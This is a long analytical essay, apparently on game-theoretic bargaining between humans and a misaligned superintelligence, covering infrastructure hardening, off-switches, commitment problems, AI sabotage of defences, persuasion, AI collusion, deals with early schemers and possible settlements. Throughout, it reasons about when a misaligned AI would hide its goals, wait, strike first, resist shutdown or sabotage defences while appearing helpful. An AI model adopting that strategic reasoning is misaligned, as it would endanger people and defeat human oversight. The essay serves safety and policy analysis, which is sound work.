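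The growth estimates support him. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that rate, a five-year head start would mean 32 times. Fully automated factories could also equip armed forces that need no soldiers, so a large population would no longer help France much.

But France could make an attack a bad choice even if it would lose. It produces about 3% of the world's economic output, so an AI that already controlled most of the rest would gain little by conquering it. France's nuclear-armed submarines could also destroy many data centres and robot factories. This deterrent is strongest while the AI would need years to rebuild, and weakens as doubling times get shorter. It may also fail if the AI thinks France could build a rival to it.

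It would be much safer if no single AI commanded all those factories. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought AI-run police forces were unlikely to be able to resist a national military. He saw more hope in dividing the military itself. A government might buy AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. He thought the bigger problem was that all of these systems might be misaligned, join forces against humans and share what they gained.

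Davidson asked why the AIs would join forces with one another rather than with some group of humans, since a single AI that sided with the humans could report all the others. Finnveden replied that AIs far more capable than humans would probably find a way to communicate, and that humans were unlikely to credibly offer them a large share of future resources. He also thought that once AIs were capable enough, humans would probably no longer be able to tell which ones were misaligned.

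Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would survive a misaligned supplier, but he didn't expect it to do so. In his scenario, this would slow the country down in its race with China, the government already believes its AIs are safe, and the AIs are superhuman at politics and persuasion. He may well be right about the politics, but separate suppliers still seem worth having, because a conspiracy among five systems has more chances to leak than a plan made by one. The suppliers would need separate factories as well as separate software, since two armies that get their spare parts from the same plant both depend on whoever controls it.

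Limits on fully automated weapons would similarly preserve some human control. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage at which every country depends wholly on an automated military, and says that AIs could then take over trivially if they wanted to. If people still had to fuel, load or release the weapons, their refusal would matter. But such a rule would slow an army in battle, and no country will want to follow it while its rivals don't. It would be especially hard to enforce for drones, because Ukraine has shown that small workshops can make them in large numbers. Denain and Rivière think world drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030.

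### Power that nobody can switch off

Resilient infrastructure can make it harder to shut down AI systems. Regional grids that can run alone, large stores of fuel, spare transformers and satellite internet will keep data centres running along with hospitals. A data centre with its own gas turbines or nuclear reactor may keep running when the public grid fails, which also means a government may not be able to turn it off by cutting grid power.

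The two aims are easier to reconcile if hospitals and water pumps have generators on site, while large data centres have limited fuel and a separate power line with a switch that only a person standing next to it can operate. Because software couldn't reach the switch, it would also protect data centres from remote attacks like the one on Ukraine's grid in 2015. Terrorists or a hostile state might still send someone to pull the switch, so it would need guards.

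The ability to cut power to an AI's data centres gives people little leverage if using it would do them too much harm. By the time a dangerous AI exists, hospitals, banks, power companies and the AIs that defend their networks may all depend on other programs running in the same data centres. In the last example, humans could credibly refuse a demand for 10% because they would lose only 2% by cutting the power. If they came to depend on those data centres so heavily that they would lose 12%, they would do better to give in, even though the switch still worked and the AI still had no robots of its own.

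## Could an AI wait, persuade, sabotage or strike before the defences are ready?

An AI that expects people to depend more on its data centres every year has a good reason to postpone a fight. In the examples so far, the odds of winning (p) and the costs of fighting have been fixed. In reality both sides would expect them to change, and an AI can choose when to fight. It may also be able to stop people from building good defences, or talk them out of resisting.

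### Waiting for better odds

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how large, rapid *power shifts*, meaning changes over time in the odds of winning, can lead two sides into a war that both would rather avoid, even if neither is mistaken about anything. The side that is stronger for now could fight and lock in a large share, so the weaker side has to promise it at least as much over the coming years to prevent a war. But once the weaker side has grown stronger, it will be tempted to break this promise, and Powell argues that it is certain to want to if the shift is large and fast enough. The stronger side can see this coming, so it fights while it still has the advantage. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it later.

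While AIs are still improving, humans are in a stronger position now than they will be later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned AI would win a war 60% of the time today and 95% of the time in three years. If everything at stake is worth 1, suppose also that fighting would make the AI lose 0.05 and humans lose 0.07, whoever won. Attacking today is then worth 0.33 to humans (1 − 0.60 − 0.07). In three years, the most they could get by bargaining would be 0.10 (1 − 0.95 + 0.05). The AI could offer them 0.40 today, but it could take most of that back later. Humans who understood this would attack now, or shut the AI down if they still could.

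Goldstein adds that the rising side may expect such an attack and strike first. He gives several reasons to expect large power shifts in AI's favour: AIs improve with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they increasingly help to build their own successors. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare", so there is little history to learn from. Sudden military shifts are a closer comparison. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to avoid facing a nuclear-armed Iraq later.

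Israel knew that Iraq was hostile, but a misaligned AI would probably hide its goals. Humans would then see no reason to attack, and the AI could wait, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*. Hardening can't prevent this, but it can make the wait longer, because the AI has to grow further before it can attack safely. If there were a 10% chance each year that somebody found the AI out, the chance over five extra years would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). That is a serious risk for the AI, though it would presumably get better at hiding as it became more capable.

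Humans would also have to keep paying for their defences during a long wait. Powell describes a second reason for war: a state may fight because guarding against an enemy forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it. In the earlier hardened example, war is worth 0.10 to humans, and they keep 0.20 if the AI is content with 80%. If their defences used up more than half of that 0.20, they would do better to fight. Respirators are far too cheap to cause this problem, but a permanent race to build more drones than the AI might cause it.

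### Attacking before the defences are ready

Hardening is also a power shift, this time against the AI. Suppose the AI wins with probability p1 if it attacks now and p2 if it waits until the defences are finished. Attacking now is worth p1 − c_A. Once the defences are finished, the most that humans would concede instead of fighting is p2 + c_H. No later deal can satisfy the AI if

p1 − c_A > p2 + c_H, which is the same as p1 − p2 > c_A + c_H.

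In words, the AI should attack now if hardening will lower its odds by more than the two sides' costs of fighting put together. For example, suppose its odds are due to fall from 0.95 to 0.75, and the costs are 0.05 for the AI and 0.07 for humans. Attacking now is worth 0.90 to the AI, while the best later deal is worth 0.82. The drop of 20 points is larger than the combined costs of 12, so announcing this programme would start the war it was meant to prevent. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section.)

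A smaller drop could also prompt the AI to attack early. If hardening lowered its odds only to 0.85, a later deal could be worth as much as 0.92 to the AI, which is better than attacking now. But by then the AI would accept as little as 0.80, and humans might offer no more than that. To hold off, it would have to trust them to offer more than they had to.

In this condition, c_A is the cost to the AI of attacking today. While AIs still depend on people for physical production, that cost might be 0.20 instead of 0.05. Attacking would then be worth 0.75 to the AI, less than the 0.82 it would get from the later deal. This is a strong argument for hardening before AIs become self-sufficient. Finishing before any AI has much chance of winning would be safer still, since an AI with a one-in-ten chance gains almost nothing by attacking early.

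Surprise can create the same problem without any building programme. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe Powell's finding that an advantage from striking first works like a large, rapid power shift, because a side that holds back gives the advantage to the other. Suppose the AI wins 95% of the time if it strikes first and 80% if humans do. If losses from fighting are 0.05 for the AI and 0.07 for humans, striking first is worth 0.90 to the AI and 0.13 to humans. These add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both. If resilient infrastructure lowered the AI's odds after a surprise attack to 85%, its first strike would be worth only 0.80, and there would be room for a deal again. Hand-operated pumps and spare transformers are useful because they limit what an AI's first strike can achieve without helping humans launch one.

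### Small steps and sudden jumps

So far the AI has compared one attack with one later deal. In practice, land, computing power and factories produce benefits every year, so humans can give the AI a share each year. Suppose the AI always values the current year's benefits at a tenth of the total and everything later at nine-tenths.

If the AI's odds of success will fall from 0.95 to 0.75 next year, attacking now is worth 0.90, as before. The best later deal is worth 0.82, but it covers only nine-tenths of the total, so it counts for about 0.74. Humans would have to make up the other 0.16 from this year's benefits, which are worth only 0.10, so even giving the AI all of them wouldn't be enough.

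Now suppose the AI's odds of winning fall by one percentage point a year for twenty years. An attack next year will be worth 0.89 to the AI, or 0.801 today after discounting. The AI will wait if it gets another 0.099 from this year's benefits, so humans have to give it 99% of those benefits. The share it requires falls to 98% the year after and 80% in the twentieth year. Once its odds stop falling, it will accept 70%. Humans keep very little in the early years, but there is no war, and nobody has to trust a long-term promise, because the AI gets its share every year and could still attack if it didn't.

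Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, reached a similar conclusion about states that bargain over land. In his model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each division sets the odds of winning a war in the next round, so the concessions themselves shift power. The states never fight as long as a small change in territory changes the odds only slightly, because one side can always find a demand that the other would rather accept than fight over. War becomes possible when a single concession makes the odds jump. Fearon's example is land on the far side of a river or mountain range.

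Peace in Fearon's model isn't always good for the weaker state. If each piece of land greatly improves the larger state's odds of winning a war, it takes over the smaller state piece by piece, and the smaller one never finds a good moment to fight. If each piece improves those odds only a little, the demands stop at a stable division. This may be the best argument for hardening against an AI that is willing to wait. A hundred extra data centres will add less to the AI's odds if people have working filters and weapons they still control, so its peaceful gains are more likely to stop while humans have something left.

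However, the yearly payments work badly with a very patient AI. If it values this year's benefits at only 1% of the total and its chance of a successful takeover starts at 95%, the payments are too small to make up for waiting once that chance falls by more than about a tenth of a percentage point a year. An AI that wants the universe would be even more patient. It would wait only if it expected humans to treat it well in the future, or if its chance of success were not falling.

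An AI's odds of winning a war wouldn't have to fall as defences improve, because its own progress tends to raise them. If the two effects roughly cancelled out each year, neither side would gain by attacking early. Hardening that keeps pace with AI is therefore less dangerous than a crash programme that starts late. While AIs are too weak to win a war, governments can build defences as fast as they like.

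A defence that is already running deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, but announcing one that will be ready in three years lets the attacker know it has three years to act. Governments should therefore publicise the defences they have finished and say little about when the rest will be ready. Starting early is still a better protection than secrecy, because governments probably couldn't keep much secret from an AI that worked for them, and nobody can order 300 million respirators in secret.

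Some defences would be hard to agree on. Goldstein argues that compromise over an off-switch is unusually difficult because accepting one would make the AI weaker. He makes the same point about limits on an AI's right to improve itself. An AI that people trusted might avoid the dispute by agreeing to the off-switch and then building it badly.

### Building the defences badly

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo shared Demski's worry that allied AIs would sabotage the defences. Buterin had imagined a wearable device that could print and inject medicines as soon as its owner was exposed to a new infection. Kokotajlo replied that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would be the only ones developing such devices, and would sabotage them whenever this helped their plans. Another commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI could invent a deadly virus and then produce filters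 that stopped every virus except that one.

Davidson thought a company might be able to detect sabotage. It could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. That training might also remove some of the misalignment. Davidson admitted that a company was unlikely to go to so much trouble and that it was unclear how much it would help.

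Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. He argued that if its leaders really cared about preventing a concentration of power, they would be developing better ways to govern companies like their own and lobbying to make these compulsory. They aren't, but the public doesn't conclude that they are evil, because there is no consensus that they should be doing this. Similarly, a misaligned AI could make a show of working on many impressive defences, except the ones that would stop it.

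Finnveden took a position between the two. He thought pressure from a few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but pressure from the US government and most of civil society would have a large one. A company's employees have that stronger kind of power over their own AIs, so he expected a substantial effect if all of them wanted good defences and ran Davidson's test. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company united in distrusting its AI. He had been imagining one whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees worried.

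That leaves less disagreement than it first seemed, but Davidson's test may not be enough for a few worried employees to convince the rest of their company. Suppose an AI hides five good ideas, and human experts have an independent 20% chance of finding each one. They then have a 67% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). But an honest AI would miss some ideas too. If experts would find an idea that an honest AI had missed half of the time, then finding one raises the odds of sabotage by only about a third (0.67 ÷ 0.5). Leaders who already trusted the AI would hardly change their minds. Many tests over several years could build a stronger case, if the leaders kept paying for them.

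People would do better to rely on defences they can check for themselves. A laboratory can test a filter by blowing particles of different sizes through it and counting how many come out, so Viliam's trick would be difficult there. It would be much easier with a vaccine, or with the software that searches sewage for new diseases, because few people could recognise a subtle flaw in either. Designs that existed before AIs did most of the research are also safer from this trick.

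An AI may not need to sabotage anything, though. If officials neglect a good idea on their own, as they have with respirators, an AI that stays silent about it looks the same as an honest AI assigned to other work.

Kokotajlo also expected the leading AIs and their companies to buy up, join or crush their competitors in 2028. He thought they might hold back independent researchers with "regulation and distractions". To do this, an AI would need political influence more than technical skill.

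### Winning without a fight

An AI that governments trust can get most of what it wants without fighting. Filters, proven-correct software and spare power transformers don't protect against an AI whose advice officials have chosen to take. Buterin warns that an AI could convince enough people that they don't need to defend themselves against superintelligence, and that anyone who tries is a criminal.

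Persuasion can also undo the bargaining benefits of defences that work perfectly. In the earlier hardened example, humans can refuse any offer below 10%. If the AI convinced them that it would win 95% of the time, they would think a war was worth nothing (1 − 0.95 − 0.05) and might accept an offer of 1%. Goldstein worries more that humans will be overconfident. He expects many people to be so sure that AIs will stay obedient that they see no need to bargain, which could lead them to reject a deal they should have taken.

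As a remedy, Buterin wants a more varied media landscape, so that no single platform shapes what everyone believes, and he thinks the internet is already slowly moving that way. He also wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by an analyst only slightly less intelligent. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for dangerous links and false rumours. Buterin accepts that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to equip important decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. Many of them already consult several AIs.

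Kokotajlo thought the remedy failed here. In his scenario no other American company is close to the leader, so nobody can supply an analyst that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable. The Chinese company's AIs may be capable enough, but it has raced just as hard, and its AIs are misaligned too. American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese analyst anyway, and he thought they would be right not to. He added that nobody in the scenario ever works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so a personal AI would have the same problem as the AI it was guarding against.

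The defences may also come too late. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story and predicted that he would get stuck on the analysts. Kokotajlo expected that nobody would be able to build them until 2028, when the leading AI might already be working against whoever tried. Yudkowsky raised a similar concern about people who, in 2025, were already developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots. He asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built one beforehand.

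Kokotajlo's objection seems right for a contest of arguments between two AIs, which the less capable one will probably lose. But some evidence is simple enough for an ordinary official to understand. Davidson imagined people catching an AI trying to copy itself out of its data centre, or showing by experiment that it had withheld an answer it knew. He admitted that a careful AI might choose only plans too complicated for another AI to expose, but doing so would rule out some of its simplest options.

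Varied media seem to be the weaker half of Buterin's remedy. A superintelligence could write for a thousand small outlets as easily as for one large one, and people who share no news source may find it harder to agree that something is wrong. Fixed rules might help more. If no government could hand over control of its weapons without two public votes a year apart, an AI would have to keep a majority convinced for a year. It could also campaign to repeal the rule, but that would take time and people might notice.

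Hardening doesn't stop people from giving power away voluntarily, but it helps them take it back if they change their minds, as long as they haven't given away the defences as well. A town that let an AI run its waterworks can take back control if the pumps still have manual controls and somebody knows how to use them.

### Buying time

All four problems would be easier to deal with if superintelligence came later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes delaying it. Like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, it is a detailed scenario, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

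Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the delay would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The project estimates they could find 98.5% of the chips. The two governments then set a limit on how capable AIs may be and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. AIs at that level work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them.

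A limit that rises in agreed steps would make the power shift more gradual, and Fearon's model suggests that people can manage gradual shifts by bargaining. Goldstein similarly proposes capping the growth of AI abilities and preventing AIs from improving AI. The guarded data centres would also make sabotage harder to hide. Persuasion would remain a problem, because a million copies of a very persuasive human could change a lot of minds, but a superintelligent persuader would be a bigger one.

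Ten extra years is also four times the two and a half years that Snyder-Beattie set for most of his biodefence plan. A delay would let governments do this work while AIs still had little chance of winning a war, so the work would give the AIs little reason to strike early.

Even during the delay, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Humans could lose most of their control over physical production long before 2040. To address this, the plan would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all the governments involved would monitor. This would help only if people in those zones could still stop the machines.

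Astral Codex Ten also gives reasons why the delay couldn't last much longer than a decade or two. The agreement might collapse, as US-Russian nuclear arms control did. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips could use them to train a dangerous military AI, although by the project's estimate the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and methods would eventually let much smaller groups train such systems. A longer delay also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

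A sudden collapse of the agreement would be especially dangerous, because companies would start racing again and AI abilities might jump within months. Any filters, manual controls and spare parts already in place would still work, which is a good reason to build them in the first years of a delay instead of spreading the work evenly up to 2040.

Politics may be the hardest part. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have already criticised the proposal, and Axios lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. Hardening has an advantage here because a city can put filters in its schools without waiting for the US and China to agree. But without an agreement, the city might have only until 2030 to install them.

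## Could a settlement hold, and what would humans keep?

Humans and an AI could fail to reach or keep a settlement even if neither side's power were changing. Goldstein expects two other causes of war to be unusually strong between humans and AIs. The two sides may disagree about who would win, and they lack the shared stopping points that have kept many human wars limited.

### Misjudging the odds

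In the examples so far, both sides agree on the AI's chance of winning (p). Suppose instead that in the hardened world, where fighting reduces the AI's payoff by 0.10 and humans' by 0.05, the AI thinks it would win 90% of the time and humans think it would win only 70%. The AI will accept no less than 80% (0.90 − 0.10), and humans will concede at most 75% (0.70 + 0.05), so there is no deal that both prefer to war.

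No deal is available when the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The two sides can disagree by 15 points in the hardened world and still have a deal available, compared with only 3 in the unhardened world. But hardening also gives them more to disagree about, because nobody has tested defenses such as respirators and hand-operated pumps against a superintelligence.

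Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds would be hard to estimate. AI benchmark scores don't translate into chances of winning a war, and no war of this kind has ever been fought. Much of the fighting might be over computer networks instead of land. AIs also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and would make decisions far faster than human commanders. This uncertainty would matter only if the two sides judged the odds differently, which he thinks could happen because AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Either side might also bluff, and an AI could have reason to look weak while preparing and strong once it is bargaining.

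He suggests better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AIs that analyse evidence more like people do. Governments could also demonstrate their defences. If a city ran its waterworks by hand for a week, both sides would learn something about how long it could hold out. Such demonstrations are safest for defences that still work when the attacker knows all about them. The design of a respirator would be of little use to an attacker, but the layout of a power company's network could help someone break into it.

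### Places to stop

If a war did start, both sides might still want to keep it limited. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game called a *stag hunt*, in which two players do best by cooperating but cooperation is risky. The table shows what one side gets, and the game is the same for the other side:

| This side's choice | If the other side fights a total war | If the other side fights a limited war |
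|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Both sides would prefer a limited war, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If hardening let a side that held back alone keep 0.05 instead of nothing, that threshold would fall to one third. Hardening measures such as shelters and filters can therefore make restraint less risky.

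Human enemies often settle on limits to their fighting without negotiating them. Thomas Schelling called the obvious choices that make this possible *focal points*. When people try to name the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on poison gas can be a focal point, because each side expects the other to recognise it. In the Korean War, the United States and China kept their fighting within Korea.

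Goldstein worries that most of these limits depend on both sides having similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in exchange for the AI sparing theirs. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without killing other humans.

One of his remedies is to give AIs a physical state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any conflict would be about its borders. He also revives a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists", which would match each human city with a cluster of computers that the AI would lose if it attacked that city. These threats would work best while AIs can't easily replace hardware. An AI with copies of itself and spare chips in a hundred places might not be deterred much by the threat of losing one cluster.

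Goldstein also suggests bringing AIs into democratic institutions, since democracies almost never go to war with each other. This would be hard, because an AI that can copy itself could create any number of voters.

### Why would a superintelligence keep its word?

In the discussion Kokotajlo opened about Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argued that humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't verify that it was complying or enforce the deal if it wasn't. He expected it to betray them as soon as they were no longer useful.

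However, a deal doesn't need an enforcer if both sides would always rather keep it than break it. North and South Korea have had an armistice since 1953 without a peace treaty or much trust, partly because another war would be terrible for both. In the hardened example, an AI that holds 80% stays at peace only while war would leave it worse off, whatever it has promised.

Humans would therefore have to maintain their defences for as long as they wanted the deal to last. Respirators expire, crews forget how to work pumps by hand, and new software brings new flaws. After twenty quiet years, it would be hard to persuade voters to keep paying. Humans would also have to refuse any deal that required them to disarm. If they accepted an offer of 25% instead of 20% in exchange for dismantling their defences, war would be worth 97% to the AI, as in the unhardened world, and it could soon take the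 25% back.

Verification is a bigger problem. People can check some terms without tools from the AI, for example by metering the electricity that goes into a data centre or counting robots near a border. But they can't see what the AI is inventing, and a new weapon could make war worth more to it than peace even if no robot had crossed the border. Ruthenis seems right that humans couldn't verify a deal about an AI's thoughts or research. A deal about physical things is more realistic, but humans would want a large margin of safety.

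Tom Davidson pointed out in the same discussion that the AIs would have trouble trusting each other too. Humans can make promises through legal institutions that they want to preserve for other reasons. An AI plotting a takeover is already breaking the law and lying, so its fellow plotters have less reason to believe its promises. Davidson compared this to revolutions, whose winners often turn on one another.

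Lukas Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't need to rely on promises if they could arrange for each of them to hold some power after the takeover. He also still doubted that humans would offer enough, and put the chance below 50% even if an offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden accepted that a big bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI that wants little, but he didn't think a few people could give AIs legal rights that the rest of humanity wouldn't later take away.

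### Trade instead of a treaty

The law currently gives an AI very little to rely on. As Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out, AI companies own their systems and have a strong incentive to switch off or retrain one whose goals conflict with theirs. The AI can predict this, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A 2024 draft of the article used these illustrative payoffs:

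| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side, which for humans could be as simple as switching the AI off. If the AI is peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving it alone. The AI has the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and both get 1,000.

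Salib and Goldstein reject several obvious solutions. Threatening an AI with legal penalties adds little if it already expects to be shut down. Giving it a right not to be shut down won't reassure it, because humans can't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs grow more powerful. A contract in which both sides agree not to attack wouldn't help either, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

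Their solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. Humans might, for instance, give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and many years of trade could be worth far more to both sides than a victory that ended it.

To see what hardening adds, suppose trade were worth an extra 2,500 to each side. Peace would then be worth 5,500 to both, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. The game would become a stag hunt, and peace would be possible if each side expected it of the other. Now suppose instead that defences reduced the AI's gain from a surprise attack to 3,500. Trade worth only a little over 500 would then be enough to keep the AI peaceful towards peaceful humans. (The changes to the payoffs are invented.)

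But hardening doesn't change what humans gain by switching off a peaceful AI. In this example, they would still have to gain more than 2,000 from trade to prefer leaving it alone, and an AI that expected them to attack would attack first. Peace therefore also depends on humans having a reason to keep the AI running.

Trade has its own weaknesses. Courts can enforce contracts only while they are stronger than the parties, and an AI that can own property can use its profits to become more powerful. Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even if AIs become better than people at every valuable task, the AIs' time may be so valuable that they would gain by leaving some work to humans. Human labour would then still be worth something, but not necessarily enough to live on, just as most farm horses were no longer worth feeding after the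 tractor arrived, even though there were still jobs they could do.

### Deals while AIs are still weak

A deal is easier to enforce before an AI can take over. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical laboratory in March 2028 whose AIs do all its software engineering. The laboratory's safety team can't tell whether these AIs are secretly working against it, and a more capable model is coming. The paper proposes paying such AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to help prevent takeover attempts by later ones.

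In a summary of *Making deals with early schemers*, Shlegeris acknowledges that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal. A weaker one may have no better option. Hardening should therefore increase the number of AIs worth bargaining with. If an AI has a 20% chance of taking over and values each extra share equally, it will want about a fifth of everything to cooperate. If hardening cuts its chance to 4%, it will want only about a twenty-fifth. Again, these numbers are invented, and they ignore what the AI would lose if an attempt failed. An AI with diminishing returns would accept a much smaller share, as one commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* noted.

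The AI still has to believe it will get what it was promised. A commenter on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) pointed out that humans can erase an AI's memory and repeat the conversation, already knowing what it is willing to reveal. The reply was that humans can offer it something in the short term and promise to help with harmless long-term goals. The AI might also want somewhere private to think, since even considering a confession is dangerous if its developers are reading its reasoning.

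Proposals differ on when humans should pay. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* recommends waiting until much more advanced technology makes it very cheap to check what the AI did and reward it generously. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* prefers deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, so that the AI doesn't have to trust human promises for decades. Quick payment seems the better start, because a company could build a reputation for keeping small promises before it has to make large ones. Paying for confessions could produce false ones, so the company would need to reward information it could check, such as the location of a hidden back door.

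### Who would be bargaining?

AIs that could join forces against humanity might instead turn on each other. GideonF, a commenter in the discussion of Buterin's essay, thought one misaligned AI might help humans defeat two others in return for 80% of all future resources, which is more than it would get from a three-way split.

Hardening makes humans a more attractive ally. Suppose three equally powerful AIs would win together 98% of the time in an unhardened world, so each can expect about 33% of everything. If one of them joined humans, their alliance would win half the time, so humans would have to offer it about 65%. In a hardened world, the three AIs would win 85% of the time, for about 28% each. If the alliance with humans won 70% of the time, an offer of about 40% would be enough. (These odds are invented, and they leave out the costs of fighting.)

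The other AIs could respond with a better offer. Humans who won would also be left with one superintelligence without rivals, so their defences would have to work against their ally too.

Humans may not bargain as a single group either. An AI could promise one government safety and new medicines in exchange for staying neutral, then make the same offer to the next. Kokotajlo has used the Spanish conquests as precedents for this kind of takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell to an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the Inca ruler in 1532, just after a civil war had divided the empire.

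The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), warns against treating these victories as the work of a few brilliant Europeans. Indigenous allies greatly outnumbered the Spaniards and had their own aims, and epidemics did enormous damage. Smallpox killed the new Aztec ruler months before the final siege. On this account, a superintelligence trying to copy Cortés would need willing human allies, and good biodefence would remove one of the biggest advantages Cortés had.

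However, the people of Tlaxcala, who fought alongside Cortés, kept their own local government and some privileges under Spanish rule. A country that expected humanity to lose might reasonably hope for similar treatment, which would make humans easier to divide. The local control that Buterin recommends adds to this risk because, although a hundred independent defence forces are hard to hack all at once, an AI could approach each government separately. If governments publicly agreed to report every offer and to share medicines and spare parts, they would be less tempted to make separate deals.

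Restall also stresses that the conquest remained incomplete long after the Spaniards declared it finished. In what is now Chile, the Mapuche resisted so effectively that in 1641 Spain recognised their independence south of the Biobío River. More fighting followed, but they kept most of that land for over two centuries. By 1883 the Chilean army had taken it, using modern rifles, railways and the telegraph. The Mapuche had a recognisable border and made conquest difficult, but the settlement still failed once their neighbour became much stronger.

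### What humans might keep

A settlement could take several forms:

| Settlement | What humans keep | What the AI gets | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire after a bounded capture | Everything outside the area it seized | A region with its own power and industry | Its region grows faster than the rest of the world |
| A territory for AIs | Almost all inhabited land, and their own governments | A place that it controls and could lose | It builds weapons there or copies itself elsewhere |
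| A share of computing power | Control of the data centres | Computing time for its own goals | Humans cut it off, or it uses the time to become stronger |
| Earth for humans, space for AIs | Earth and its living things | The rest of the solar system | It decides that it wants Earth as well |

Sharing computing power is the easiest settlement to try first, because humans can measure how much they share, increase it gradually and stop if something goes wrong. Because humans would keep this control, the arrangement would mainly suit an AI that couldn't get a better deal.

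A separate territory gives the AI more security. Antarctica, for example, has a clear border and almost nobody to displace, and an AI there would depend on imports for years. But inspectors would need to keep visiting, because an unsupervised AI could build robots there until it no longer needed the imports.

A ceasefire after a bounded capture would probably be the least stable settlement, because the war would have shown that the AI was willing to attack. It could still leave billions of people alive, with their own governments, laboratories and armed forces. Unlike the public in *AI 2027*, they would also know what they were facing.

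In theory, the best settlement seems to be one in which humans keep Earth and the AI gets space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI in space would give up almost nothing by leaving it alone. But the AI would need Earth's factories to get into space, and once it was there, humans could no longer shut it down. Humans would therefore have the most leverage before the first launches, when they would still have little evidence about how the AI would behave later.

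How much a share is worth also depends on how fast each side grows. Suppose humans keep 25% of the economy and the AI has 75%. The AI reinvests everything, so its part doubles every year. Humans consume half of what they produce, so theirs doubles every 20 months, as in Binder's estimates. After five years, humans are eight times as rich as before, but their share has fallen to about 8%. Nobody has broken the agreement, yet the AI's industry has grown from three times the size of humans' to twelve times. To stay safe, humans would have to either spend much of their new wealth on defence or agree limits on the AI's growth at the start.

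### Restraint without kindness

An AI might also leave humans something because taking everything would make it poorer. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc instead. Hardening helps keep humans in this position, because people with their own water and power would lose less by cutting off an AI's electricity.

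Thompson then makes the AI too powerful to punish. If there are several such AIs and people can move between their territories, each AI has a reason to take less so that its miners don't leave. If the AIs collude or only one remains, it can take what it likes, but a patient AI would still rather tax the miners than rob them. Let S be what it gains by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from miners who have lost the incentive to work, and T what it could get every year by taxing them. If δ is how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's, it will choose taxation when

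δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

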